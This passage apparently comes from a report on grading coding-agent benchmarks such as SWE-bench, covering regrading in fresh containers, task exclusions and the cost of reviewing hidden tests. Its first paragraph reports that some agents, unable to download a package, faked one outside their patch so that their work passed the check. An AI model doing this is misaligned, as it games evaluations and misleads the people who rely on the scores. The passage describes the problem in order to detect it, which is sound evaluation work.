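Regrading in a fresh container can reveal faults that testing the reference patch can't. Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes as a patch and apply it to a new copy of the image. Some agents that could not download a package had created a fake one outside the patch, so their work passed in the original container but failed in the new one. A fake package inside the patch would still be there after this step, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches for signs of one.

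The list of excluded tasks matters because exclusions change the denominator of the score. Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its infrastructure, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. An agent that solves 400 of them scores 82.6%, but it would score 80% if the same 400 successes were counted against the full 500-task benchmark. *MemTrace* likewise excludes two SWE-EVO tasks that fail validation. Excluding such tasks is fairer to the agents than counting them as failures, provided that readers can find out which tasks are missing.

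*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark on finding and fixing bugs, is a useful model for the fairness review. It reports how often its reviewers accepted a candidate's hidden tests and how often they agreed, which tells readers more than a statement that experts had checked the tests. Its language-model reviewers were unanimous on 86% of about 9,000 candidates and unanimously accepted 76%. Four people then checked 50 bugs from the final dataset. All four approved the tests for 47 bugs, and three of the four approved the tests for the remaining 3.

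Such reviews take much more work than running a reference patch. The 23 engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. Aggarwal and Hu's method needs two model calls per task, so a publisher with thousands of tasks could use it to decide which ones people should examine. However, it missed 22% of the known strict tests from SWE-Bench Pro, and it doesn't run the environment.
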